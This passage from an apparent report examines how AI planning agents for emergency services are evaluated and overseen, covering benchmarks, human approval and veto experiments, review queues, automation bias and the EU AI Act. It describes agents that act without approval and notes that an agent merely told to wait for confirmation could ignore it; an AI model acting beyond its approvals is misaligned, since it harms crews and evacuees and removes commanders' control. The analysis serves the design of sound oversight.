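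The models also gave some teams more than one job. Goecks and Waytowich noticed this in the GPT-3.5 and Bard plans and wrote that GPT-4 had avoided it. But the GPT-4 plan they printed lists the dog units both for clearing the road and for finding people in the destroyed houses. The units could do one job after the other, but the plan gives no times. A scheduler would have had to give each job a start and a finish. The clash is easy to miss in a fluent plan, and the researchers apparently missed it.

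### What the drafts leave out

Later evaluations used more models and stricter scoring. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work a military staff does before proposing a plan, which is to read all the documents and then state the tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and coming decisions. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs.

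The best of twenty models got 62% of the items right. Across the main test, models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer the answer. They did well at listing constraints (72%) but poorly at identifying the points where the commander would have to decide (38%).

About 60% of the unmet requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. The rest were incomplete, misplaced or hard to classify. A commander approving a draft will find omissions harder to notice than false statements, which can at least look wrong. The commander therefore needs a list of what the plan should cover before reading the draft, much as AtomicOrchid's operator had already chosen target 36 before the software proposed it.

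Every brief also made about three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a moderately confident judgement as a confirmed fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief for one crisis and four of the five for another, in mid-sentence and without explanation. An emergency service would want to know whether its planning agent has the same problem before it has to respond to an attack or a chemical leak.

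MA-Bench has no human-written briefs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a hurried human staff would also have missed a good deal. Its crises are military, but the task resembles what a Planning Section does when it takes over a large incident.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower skill of connecting 26 analysis tools in the right order, such as feeding a rainfall forecast into a flood model. The best of 14 models matched the experts' workflow exactly in 73.4% of 233 tasks. Models often chose the wrong one of several similar tools, and accuracy fell sharply when a workflow needed more than two steps. Even small error rates compound across steps. A model that got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get two steps right 81% of the time and nine steps only 39%. However, the scoring was strict and may have rejected some usable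 workflows.

Models can also do worse with more information. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how many people would be working on a wildfire the next day. Repeating today's number gave an average error of 14.6% of the fire's usual staffing, or about 29 people on a fire that averages 200. The models' errors were larger, equivalent to 31 to 39 people on the same fire. When the researchers added records of similar past fires, five of the six models did worse, and two mostly copied the median of the examples. The test scores predictions against how many people agencies sent, which may not be how many the fire needed.

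When the language models could search a database of fire records, their accuracy on questions about those records rose from at most 16% to at least 88%. It therefore seems better to have a language model call another program for anything that program can look up or calculate.

Which plans a model should draft may also depend on how much time is available. In *RESPONSE* (2025), people compared a model's advice with human-written advice for various crises. For immediate action, they found the human advice more helpful in 57% of cases and the model's in 37.3%, but for action over the following month, they preferred the model's advice 64% of the time. Models have changed since then, but drafting the next day's plan still looks like a safer first use for them than directing the first ten minutes of a response, because staff have time to find what is missing.

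### A fire appears during planning

Leidos, a US government contractor, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have built a prototype in which several language-model agents help run a command centre. Leidos's account of the system, C2AI, which SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* reprints, follows an imagined gas explosion:

1. One agent transcribes the 911 calls, and another turns the transcripts into reports of locations and injuries.
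2. Agents watching city cameras report that a building has partly collapsed, with no visible fire.
3. Embers appear seconds later. The planning agent adds a fire truck to its recommended plan and displays "Affirm plan or provide input for revision."
4. The incident commander expects the fire to grow, and orders another engine and a ladder truck.
5. The cameras then show fire on five floors. Crews on their way see the update in the Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a map and chat application that many responders already use.

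In this scene, the agent reacts to the embers while the commander thinks about what they will become. MA-Bench suggests that this is a realistic weakness, since the models it tested were much better at describing a situation than at anticipating decisions. But the request to "affirm" directs attention to the fire truck in the plan, so a tired commander might have affirmed it without noticing that the ladder truck was missing.

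It isn't clear whether the commander's approval is always necessary. Leidos describes people approving a plan before it goes to police, fire and ambulance dispatchers. But NVIDIA's *Leidos Uses AI Agents to Cut Response Times and Boost Coordination* says agents can "initiate response coordination" through TAK to mobilise teams. This might mean the software passes on an approved order, which is level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation, or that it alerts crews by itself, which is closer to level 7.

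This is a demonstration that the developers built with synthetic 911 calls and accident scenes from a video-game engine. Neither account reports its use at a real emergency, or any measured response times or errors. Leidos describes C2AI as still on its way to operational use, though a Leidos executive says on NVIDIA's page that the system "has revolutionized emergency response".

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from simulated drone searches. In its system, an operator can tell three drones aloud to check a collapsed red-roofed building and keep a radio link open. A language model then finds the coordinates, plans each route and sets the sensors, which the operator would normally do by hand. It presents a short summary, its reasoning and the code that would fly the drones, and no drone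 flies until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it, perhaps because the wind has picked up, the reason becomes a high-priority constraint on the next draft.

Ten drone operators took part in 400 simulated trials, including trials of the methods used for comparison. Compared with a conventional command interface, the system cut the time to complete a task by about 64% and the operators' reported workload by 43%, while the success rate rose by 7%. Confirmation removes only the errors that the operator notices, and few operators could check flight code during a search. Ji and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it completely removes the risk of model errors during execution.

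MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which first conceived its own drone-planning agent for search and rescue, expects that experts could soon have to plan hundreds or thousands of missions. AtomicOrchid's operator compared each draft with an independent plan, but an expert couldn't do that for so many drafts.

### Finding faults in a commander's plan

People can also draft the plan themselves and have software look for faults. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) presents RADAR, a system that does this for firefighting with a conventional planner rather than a language model.

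RADAR works backwards from the goal to find landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. In the example, either large or small engines must reach a small fire to put it out. In the demonstration, the commander tries to send large engines, RADAR stops the order because too few are available, and the commander requests more before continuing. RADAR recomputes the landmarks after every change to the plan or the situation.

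This keeps the commander planning, which is how people retain the knowledge that Bainbridge's operators lost. But a plan can pass every landmark without an alert and still be slow or dangerous. RADAR also finds only the faults that its model covers. In the example, the model required rescuers only at a big fire, so RADAR would presumably raise no alert if the commander sent none to a small fire with someone trapped inside. The commander therefore has to check that the software's information is current and think about hazards that nobody has entered.

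Seven people tried RADAR, and all found the alerts relevant. Four wanted an alert to block the plan, while the other three wanted only a warning. A block is useful if a station really has no engines, but it stops a correct order and delays the commander if the record is out of date. A warning that the commander can override after giving a reason would probably be safer.

Language models may be better at checking drafts than at writing them. MA-Bench used a model to grade the briefs against the experts' requirements, and four human planners graded a sample of the same briefs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the planners' majority was 0.54, while the planners' average agreement with one another was 0.43. The model had the experts' checklist for each crisis, which a commander at a new incident would not have. But a fire service could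 write checklists for common incidents, such as building collapses, and have a model compare each draft with the relevant one.

### Turning orders into constraints

A language model can also leave the assignments to a solver, a program that searches for a plan within exact constraints. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone dispatch, describes the language model as turning people's instructions into tasks, constraints and preferences without replacing the solver.

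Some instructions are easy to translate into input for a solver. In an example from *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026), the model sets the maximum number of weekly visits to a village to zero. Priorities are harder to translate. Another example adds three points to the score for anyone in the two groups with the least education. If the staff had only asked to favour these people, the model would have had to choose how many points to add. That choice is the same kind of decision as setting the weight on a rescuer's life, so a commander should see the number before the solver uses it.

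*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between the language model and the solver. The model translates an order into signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach that point within 30 minutes". A filter calculates whether the vehicle can satisfy each clause. If it can satisfy them all, the solver plans a route. Otherwise, the model reports the impossible part to the operator and suggests a change.

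In one test, a school bus had to leave at 8:30, make three stops and return to its starting point within half an hour. This was impossible because a road closure cut off one stop until 9:00. GPT-4o classified the mission as feasible, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no definite answer, and the filter rejected it.

But the filter can check only the formulas it receives, and those that Choi and colleagues print contain mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the instruction to return as a requirement to be at the starting point at some time during the half hour, which the bus meets before it moves. Llama 4 required the bus to make its stops in a particular order, which nobody had asked for. If the road had been open, the solver could have found a route that satisfied GPT-4o's formula but left the bus at its last stop. The same mistake in a rescue drone's plan could leave out the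 flight home.

Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the filter still wouldn't detect them. Few commanders could find such a mistake in temporal logic, but many would notice on a map that the route doesn't return. The display could also shade each area that a constraint closes and show when it reopens. A conventional program should draw this map, because a language model that misinterpreted the order might repeat the error in its summary.

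Choi and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the filter. It tests clauses separately, so two can pass even though no plan satisfies both. For example, a crew might be able to reach either the north stairwell or the west wall by 6 p.m., but not both. The solver can also be slow. In one test, it took 286 seconds to plan a 30-second drone flight. When the software first split the order into simpler clauses, the solver took 41 seconds.

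Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that ambiguous wording still caused occasional errors when six models translated video-game testers' goals for a planner. The person can at least compare one sentence with its translation, but checking is much harder if the language model writes the whole mathematical description of the problem, including what each crew can do and how long each job takes. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) warns that the tools to validate such a description don't yet exist. An emergency service would probably do better to have specialists build and test the description beforehand, and let the language model change only a few limits in it.

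Suppose the commander of the collapsed apartment block orders everyone to stay off the west side until the shoring holds. The order could fail differently under each way of dividing the work:

| Division of work | How a crew could still end up under the wall | What the commander must check |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and the person approves | The draft sends a crew there despite the order | Every assignment, and whatever the draft leaves out |
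| The person drafts and software finds faults | The commander forgets, and nobody has told the software about the wall | Whether the software knows about the current hazards |
| The model translates and a solver plans | The constraint reopens the west side at 6 p.m., whether or not the shoring holds | Whether each constraint means what the order meant |

The last arrangement probably leaves the least to check during an incident, as long as the commander can read the constraints. Once a constraint is right, the solver applies it to every new plan, whereas a language model could break the rule when it rewrites a draft.

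### What an agent can send

The commander's approval protects crews only if the agent can't act without it. Elastic, a software company, demonstrated an agent that needs no approval. When a simulated hurricane triggers an alert, the agent considers distance and capacity, then sends 16 evacuation and intake notifications at once. If it misjudged how many people a site could take, some evacuees might be on the road before anyone noticed.

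*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a more restricted design for rescue and firefighting drones. One agent interprets the operator's command, and another finds the places it mentions on a map. A third can move drones, but only through a fixed tool and after the operator has previewed and confirmed the action. The team has used the prototype to control real drones and ground vehicles. The paper doesn't specify whether the tool blocks unconfirmed commands or the agent is only instructed to wait for confirmation.

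The difference could be important because an instruction to wait makes an unconfirmed action less likely but doesn't rule it out, just as an order about the west wall doesn't rule out a forbidden assignment in a draft. A tool that rejects unconfirmed commands would block such an action even if the agent ignored its instructions.

A fire service could build this kind of limit into the agent's permissions. For example, the agent could read crews' positions and add proposals to a list, but only the commander's console could send orders. Letting the agent message crews only to ask questions would also be risky, since a crew might take "Can you get to the west side?" as an order. Cancelling an order should need permission too, because it can leave someone without help.

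Checking permission for each action separately can miss a dangerous combination of actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) models an agent that arranges evacuations of military casualties. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may carry casualties, and other aircraft may carry supplies, but loading non-medical supplies onto the marked aircraft would misuse the marking. The software therefore has to block the first action that would make such a violation possible.

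At the collapsed apartment block, an agent might ask to release the ambulance standing by at the west wall because nobody is working there. Twenty minutes later, once the shoring holds, it might ask to send a crew in. A commander who saw the two requests separately could reasonably approve both, leaving the crew under a damaged wall with no ambulance nearby. To catch this, the software would need a rule that no crew goes in without an ambulance on standby, and it would have to apply that rule to each new request together with everything the commander had already approved.

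## Whether people can check a machine's plan against the clock

When a person must approve software's orders before they are carried out, safety depends on how well that person can judge the orders in the time available. Most experiments on this have used simulations, but one took place in a working control room in Copenhagen, where dispatchers had to decide whether to believe an alert while a caller was still on the line.

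### Copenhagen: alerts during real calls

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls and estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. If the estimate passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they believed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

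Between September 2018 and December 2019, researchers used a random number generator to choose whether the dispatcher on each flagged call saw the alert. They later checked a national registry to find out which patients had actually had a cardiac arrest. They excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 318 calls with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

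Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers caught 77.5%. But seeing the alerts made little difference to the dispatchers:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognise them | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls where the dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

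None of these differences was statistically significant. For the first row, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful gain.

### Why a better detector hardly helped

The alerts could not have improved recognition much. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged even without seeing the alerts, probably because a call that is clear enough for the software is often clear to a dispatcher too. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gain, the gap between the software and dispatchers in their earlier study, but from 90.5% the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

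Most alerts were also wrong, because cardiac arrests are rare. Out of every 10,000 calls, about 66 involved a cardiac arrest, and the software caught 56 of them. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 9,934 calls, or about 258, so only 17.8% of its alerts were right. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time.

This may be why they sometimes ignored correct alerts, missing 22 arrests while an alert was displayed. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. A doubtful dispatcher could therefore only keep questioning the caller. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert they were shown and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them, so they seem to have reached the conclusion at their own pace in both cases.

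Explaining the alerts might not have solved the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also wanted fewer false alerts. That would probably help more, because a dispatcher who has seen four wrong alerts for every right one has good reason to doubt the next.

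The trial is still unusual. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed research from around the world in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* and called for more testing under real conditions before services use such systems routinely.

### Giving up a right answer

Copenhagen's dispatchers sometimes stuck with their own judgement when the software was right. Michael Sayre, who co-wrote the trial, is medical director of Seattle's fire department, where the greater danger is that a dispatcher will accept a wrong prompt. Other medical staff also make this mistake.

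*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A real product would probably mislead its users less often, but the results show that experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

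To isolate the effect of time pressure, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with software's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of consultations, wrong advice led an expert to change a judgement they had got right alone. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied significantly more on the advice.

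Rosbach and colleagues note, however, that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. The effect may depend partly on when people see the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that non-experts in a hurry relied too much on advice they saw before making up their own minds, although they also decided faster with it.

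The most encouraging result comes from trauma staff. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The providers made more correct decisions when software gave them a summary and a recommendation than when they had no software, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone didn't significantly improve on no software, but it also wasn't significantly worse than a summary with a recommendation. Neither form of help slowed their decisions.

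In these cases the recommendation came at the end, after many participants had already made an initial decision. They could use it to check their own answer, much as AtomicOrchid's operator did with target 36. A commander could do the same by choosing where the cutting gear should go before opening the software's plan. Nobody has time to make a complete second plan for eight crews, but one or two independent choices would give the commander something to compare with the software's plan.

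### Pilots who approve and cadets who veto

Approving a plan is harder than judging one patient, because a fault may lie in how the software carries out a sensible instruction. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots with a system that needed their consent before it acted. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents, and every descent contained a conflict. In some, air traffic control's instructions had incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at spotting faulty execution. A commander who approves "search the north side" might overlook that the crew's route passes the west wall.

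Other researchers have tried letting software act unless someone objects. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which 12 students, cadets and officers supervised four simulated military drones. In one version, the software recommended schedule changes, but the person ordered every strike. In another, the software armed the drones and struck the targets itself, after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

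The veto version reduced waiting and had the best average score in busy sessions, but its lead was statistically significant only over the version with recommendations. Participants were supposed to stop strikes on targets that a message had removed from the plan. Across all versions, they let one such strike happen in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. They made more of these errors with the veto version and the most basic display than with the other versions, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

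Only three people used each version, so the experiment can't show which arrangement is better. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier drone study in which approval worked better than both a veto and manual control. Their version with recommendations also didn't test approval alone, because the person had to start each strike as well as judge it.

A veto also leaves people unsure when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, had working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers try out a future system in which controllers would step in only for exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify because nothing had gone wrong yet, but stepping in late was just as difficult. An incident commander watching a crew approach a doubtful building would face the same choice.

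In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred automation to wait for their consent before acting. When they were short of time, had a heavy workload or thought the decision unimportant, they moved towards letting it act unless they vetoed it. These preferences conflict in an emergency, where a decision may be both urgent and important.

### From 60 proposals an hour to 72

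Suppose one person has to approve every proposal from a planning agent. In this invented example, proposals arrive at random, averaging 60 an hour, and reviews average 45 seconds each. The reviewer is busy for about 45 minutes of each hour, which seems manageable.

But several proposals may arrive together, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a proposal's arrival to a decision is

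1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of proposals that arrive in an hour and *μ* is the number the person could review in an hour of constant work, here 80. With 60 proposals, the answer is 1/20 of an hour, or 180 seconds. Only 45 of those seconds go on the review itself.

With 72 proposals an hour, the average time becomes 1/8 of an hour, or 450 seconds. A one-fifth increase in proposals has made each take two and a half times as long on average. At 80 or more an hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as the rush lasts. A service could therefore test universal approval for months in ordinary conditions and find that it works, then have crews waiting for orders when the most people need help.

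The model assumes that the reviewer never hurries. A real reviewer could bring the average back to about 180 seconds by cutting each review from 45 seconds to 39. Orders would go out on time and waiting times would look normal to a manager, but the reviewer would have checked every proposal less thoroughly.

Research on AI agents suggests that people check less closely when time is short. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, their confidence in the AI and the time they had. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output, and sometimes they didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, a shortcut that saves time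 only if the agent follows the plan.

Most of the delay may come from people not noticing that a drone needs them, rather than from queues. In Mitchell and colleagues' busy sessions, this accounted for 72% of the waiting, and queues for only 11%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a simulation in which lost awareness of the situation reduced the number of drones one person could supervise by 36%, even when the person only had to handle exceptions.

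Several changes would shorten the queue, at least in the model:

| Arrangement with 72 proposals an hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| One person reviews them all | 450 seconds |
| Two people share the queue | 56 seconds |
| One person reviews only a quarter of them | 58 seconds |
| The same, but each review takes 90 seconds | 164 seconds |
| One person reviews them all, but the software makes only half as many | 82 seconds |

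Adding a second reviewer looks like the best option, but it requires another skilled person. The two reviewers could also approve decisions that are dangerous together, such as one releasing the standby ambulance while the other sends a crew under the wall.

### Reviewing only some decisions

If a service can't add reviewers, it could ask one person to review only high-stakes orders, or only irreversible ones. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tried something similar with Dutch health professionals who sorted simulated patients during a pandemic. The software handled the routine cases and passed on the moral dilemmas, such as two patients who needed the last intensive-care bed. The participants found this faster than deciding every case themselves with the software's advice.

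But five of the six who tried it had trouble keeping an overview. Whenever the software sent a routine patient to intensive care, it used up a bed that one of their own patients might need, so they felt they had to watch its decisions too. A commander would have the same problem if routine assignments used up the crews. Reviewing only irreversible orders, such as sending someone under an unsupported wall, wouldn't avoid this, but a service could at least list many of those orders in advance.

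Software could also hand people the cases it is least sure about, but showing them its own suggestion may do harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where its confidence was low. Seeing its top two answers made people more accurate when it was right but gave them no meaningful help when it was wrong. The researchers didn't find this pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A planning agent might therefore do better to ask a commander "Is the shoring holding?" than to ask for approval of a plan that assumes it is.

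### Approving limits in advance

People can also approve the rules beforehand and let the software apply them. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this by having the health professionals fill in a questionnaire about whom to favour based on age, profession, gender and family situation. The software then placed every patient by itself. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average or 1 for mild, and needed 2.5 for intensive care. Each preference added 0.25 points for patients who fitted it and subtracted 0.25 for those who didn't.

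These small numbers could outweigh the symptoms. If someone expressed all four preferences, a severely ill patient who fitted none of them would score 2 points and go to an ordinary ward, while an average patient who fitted them all would score 3 and go to intensive care. A person answering one question at a time could easily miss this. Before approving such rules, a fire service could have the software show their results in a dozen invented incidents, including some awkward ones.

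All seven participants disliked being unable to overrule the software. They could ask for reasons, but patients kept arriving while they read. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. The study was small and mainly measured how people felt about each arrangement, so it can't show which one placed patients best. It suggests that people who set the limits will still want to be able to stop the software, but may be too busy to know when they should. The limits can also go out of date, as STaC's limit of six drop-offs could have.

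### Changing the plan less often

A new plan for eight crews may differ from the last one for only two of them. Marking those changes would let a reviewer skip the other six crews, but the evidence for this is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues found that people supervising drones had more attention to spare with a coloured timeline than with the same facts in a table. When the display also highlighted future bottlenecks, people tried to fix the whole schedule and neglected the drones that needed them immediately. A list of changes should therefore probably contain only what the commander has to decide now. The main danger of such a list is that a mistake in the first plan never appears as a change, so a crew wrongly sent to the west side at 2 p.m. could stay there through five approved revisions.

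The software could also freeze each crew's assignment until the crew finishes its current task. Players in AtomicOrchid seldom obeyed orders to drop a task, so such orders often achieve little anyway. If half of the 72 proposals an hour would have interrupted work under way, a freeze would remove them and reduce the average time to a decision to 82 seconds. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, scores fell when the number of events that forced a change of plan rose from 7 to 13, but those events came from outside, and a freeze can't prevent outside events such as a wall shifting. The freeze would need exceptions for danger to the crew and for someone nearby in urgent need, and the software might not know about either.

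### When nobody answers

Any system that asks for approval or allows a veto needs a rule for what happens when the person doesn't respond. In Mitchell and colleagues' veto version, the strike went ahead if the person didn't respond. That is a poor rule for an order to enter a damaged building, since a crew can usually wait outside safely, but waiting is dangerous in a suspected cardiac arrest.

The Copenhagen figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of sending help by default. If every alert had triggered the full response, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests across both halves of the trial, and the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. That increase in ambulances is only 2.7%, which a service might accept on an ordinary day. But a default takes effect most often when people are too busy to answer, which is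 also when ambulances are scarcest.

The time limit also matters, as the DEFACTO calculation showed. If reviews average 45 seconds and vary as they do in the queueing model, a person would finish only 49% of them within 30 seconds, even with no queue. The default would apply to the rest, so a service should choose it as carefully as any other order.

### Practising without the software

Practice at allocating crews by hand could help people notice a bad plan and take over when the software fails. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the software. This doesn't prove that practice would have the same effect on other people, and the radiologists' results show that even very experienced people can follow wrong advice. The London crash of 4 November 1992 is better evidence that practice could help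 people take over, because staff who were still using paper coped well without the computer.

Practising manual allocation on live calls would slow the service down, so a quiet shift or a simulator is safer. Neither is much like the busiest hour, when skill alone won't replace the software. If allocating a crew by hand takes three minutes, one person can make 20 allocations an hour, so 72 would need four people working almost without a break. A service that has cut its staff to one reviewer can't go back to manual work during that hour unless it can quickly call in three more people who have also practised.

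## What the law requires people to decide

People can't catch every bad order in time, but the European Union's AI Act doesn't list any emergency service orders that only a person may give. It puts much of the software these services use in a high-risk category and requires that people can understand, override and stop it. But it doesn't forbid software from sending an ambulance before a person approves it. The rules for this category take effect on 2 December 2027.

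### Which emergency software is high-risk

Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders such as police, firefighters and medical crews, or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. An emergency service, which the Act calls the deployer, can still use a high-risk system, but both the service and the company that provides the system take on extra duties.

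Software that recommends an ambulance is clearly in this category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so requiring a dispatcher to approve the recommendation doesn't make the software low-risk. One of the guidelines' examples of a high-risk system closely resembles the Copenhagen software, which listened to calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Seattle's prompts would presumably count too, because they classify a caller's problem as minor.

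Planning software for a commander on the scene is less clearly high-risk. The Act refers to dispatching services, and moving a crew from the north side of a collapsed building to the west wall may not count as dispatch. But one of the Commission's examples of high-risk software is a wildfire system that clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even though people make the decision. By that reasoning, GICoordinator would probably be high-risk too.

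The draft also says that first responders may include search and rescue organisations, though each member state decides which services count. A European equivalent of SAROPS would therefore probably be high-risk if it recommended a search pattern for each aircraft, but might not be if it only forecast drift.

| What the software does | Probable status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends an ambulance, or sends one itself | High-risk |
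| Recommends where a commander's crews should work | Probably high-risk |
| Recommends a search pattern for each aircraft | Probably high-risk |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |

The Commission treats agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. In a command centre like the one Leidos and NVIDIA demonstrated, the agent that transcribes calls would fall under the same rules as the agent that drafts the plan.

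Software can count as AI under the Act without learning from data, because the Act's list of AI technologies includes search and optimisation. But a simple rule written entirely by people, such as "send the nearest free ambulance", may not qualify. The Act might therefore not cover a system like London's in 1992, even though that system's allocation rule did a great deal of harm when the records were wrong.

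The draft guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a recommendation is only preparation

Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, on the grounds that they don't materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

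- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- compares completed decisions with past patterns, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission largely rules out the last exemption for planning software. Suppliers would most like to use this one, because a commander who approves a plan can seem to make the real assessment. General background information can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation on the case in hand can't, because it plays a decisive role in the decision. For example, a warning that flood risk is high in the east tonight might qualify, but a recommendation to move ambulance 12 there would not.

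Some of the draft's examples make this distinction less clear. The draft exempts software that interprets weather data to help prioritise firefighters before a probable emergency, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. But under the same draft, a company can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The two statements are compatible if the software supplies only background, but a company whose software ranks fire stations by need could easily cite the weather example to claim an exemption.

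Small design choices could change whether RADAR, the program that looks for faults in a fire commander's plan, is exempt. The draft allows an exemption for software that flags errors in finished human work. RADAR's alerts might qualify if they came after the commander had finished, but RADAR checks the plan as the commander writes it. If it also proposed a substantially different plan, it would lose the exemption for improving completed work.

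No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, behaviour or performance at work. Software that estimates from a call whether a patient's heart has stopped probably does this, and planning software that predicts which firefighter is getting tired might too.

The company decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and show the document to national authorities if they ask. Emergency services should probably ask for this document before buying, since otherwise the first outside check may come after an accident.

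### The power to override and stop

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
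4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The on-the-loop version of AtomicOrchid, where headquarters couldn't cancel an assignment, would probably have failed this test. A stop button for each assignment would have helped with the fourth and fifth items.

A safe stop is harder to define for a dispatch centre than for a single machine such as a search drone, which can land, because the centre still has to answer calls. When the London ambulance service's dispatch computer froze on 4 November 1992, staff could switch to paper. If it had frozen nine days earlier, just after the service had taken the paper away, it could have been far more dangerous. Whether a stop button leaves patients safe therefore depends on staff and equipment outside the software.

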